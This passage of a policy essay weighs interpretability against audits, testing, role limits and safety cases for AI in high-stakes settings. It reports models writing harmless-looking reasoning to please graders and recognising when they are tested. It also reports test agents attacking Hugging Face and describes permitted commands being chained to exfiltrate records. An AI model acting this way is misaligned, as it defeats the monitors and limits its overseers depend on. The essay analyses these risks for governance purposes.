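The AI Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and criminal justice, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once the duties apply, a black box could comply if it came with good documentation, trained supervisors and an adequate explanation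 of each decision.

### What developers have promised

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people can't stop the progress of AI but can steer it. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reports that the essay set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. The goal is to inspect black boxes better, not to replace them with interpretable models. It will be hard to check whether Anthropic has met it, because calculating the share of problems a method detects requires knowing how many the model has. Researchers could plant known faults in a model and count how many the method finds, but the faults that matter most may be of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

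Fully understanding a model would take longer than detecting most of its problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei's estimate that it will be five to ten years before developers can reliably understand what happens inside their models. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* disputes that interpretability is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, though its author used to believe it was. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warned that the gap could widen.

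More recent commitments put less emphasis on interpretability. OpenAI now favours safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

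Under OpenAI's guidelines, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, watch agents live, and pause a run automatically before it causes harm. They should also hide a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its work in training. A grader that saw the reasoning might reward the model for writing harmless-looking thoughts, and monitors could then no longer rely on them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers, who would all be company employees, should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run.

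These guidelines covered only training, whereas Feakins and colleagues' definition concerns deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, goes further, describing reviews before each stage from research to public release. It also says that OpenAI has introduced safety cases and evaluates how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model does better on this measure if it writes down its intention to cheat. The measure is useful for monitoring, but a monitor can catch such a model without anyone understanding how it formed that intention.

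On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026).

On the same day, Amodei (2026) published a proposal for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the general pace of progress. He mentions looking inside a model as a factor in the risk of losing control of it, but interpretability isn't one of the five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of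 a model. They could also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei's essay doesn't propose values for those thresholds, so it's unclear how much interpretability, if any, a developer would need.

### Substitutes for an interpretable model

**Outside audits** address the problem that made COMPAS difficult to study, because an evaluator with an employee's access could look up facts that Rudin's group had to infer. Diario TI compares Amodei's version of these audits to bank supervision. But the commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Concern for intellectual property also kept the COMPAS formula secret.

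**Testing a system where it will be used** can reveal faults that nobody could find by inspecting the model. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. A hospital with different machines could have found the problem by testing the network on its own patients.

Tests provide less assurance about rare failures. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each task, independently of the others, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. An agent that fails once in 333 tasks therefore has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. If it then performed 10,000 tasks a day, it would fail about 30 of them. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work. OpenAI evidently doesn't take that for granted, since its guidelines require developers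 to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

**Limits on the role** reduce the harm an agent can do, whatever its reasons. The hospital could let its agent read error logs and propose repairs but leave the changes to a technician. These limits only work if the agent can't get around them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded from the incident that developers should not rely on isolated test environments alone. Limits also make the agent less useful, since it can't repair a fault when no technician is available.

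**Keeping the final decision in a readable rule** suits the parole file best, because the prisoner's lawyer can still contest the result in detail, which no audit or average test result would allow. For agents, a readable rule can only allow or block commands. It might block any command that deletes patient records, but a series of permitted commands could still do damage, for example by copying the records one at a time to somewhere unsafe.

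A parole board could therefore come close to what an interpretable model offers. The hospital would have to combine several of these measures. They would help it prevent or limit damage, but they would not provide a reliable explanation of why the agent acted as it did.

### The case against a strict mandate

Rudin herself warns that her first rule, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from developing machine learning where it would benefit society. A stricter law that required an interpretable model in every high-stakes role would rule out the hospital's agent and any uninterpretable medical system, even one that diagnoses more patients correctly than interpretable models do.

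Her own rule avoids most of this loss because it bans a black box only when an equally accurate alternative exists. Some loss remains, because the test may miss a small but real difference, as in the example with 1,000 prisoners, and companies may invest less in black boxes that would have been clearly better in a few years. Repeating the comparison every few years would help with the second problem, since a vendor could then show that its black box had improved.

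The more serious objection is that vendors could comply in name only. A vendor could add a layer of named concepts that has little effect on the system's output, or compare its product with a badly tuned rival. thezvi has the same worry about mandatory risk reports, which he thinks companies could game fairly easily. He claims that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's AI law and keeps another that it takes more seriously.

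The best reply is to make compliance depend on something the vendor's opponents can test. Under Rudin's first rule, a university team with access to the data could end a product's sales by building an equally accurate interpretable model. The team would have a strong reason to tune its model well, and lawyers could check whether they can follow it. This approach would work for tabular data and perhaps for case files.

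Outsiders couldn't build an interpretable model to compete with an AI agent, so requiring agents to be interpretable would ban them. Some politicians want a ban on the most powerful systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes US congressman Greg Casar, who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed outlawing AI that is too powerful for people to control. A ban may be justified for some roles, but its supporters would have to defend it by the danger of the systems, not by Rudin's argument that an interpretable model would do the job just as well.
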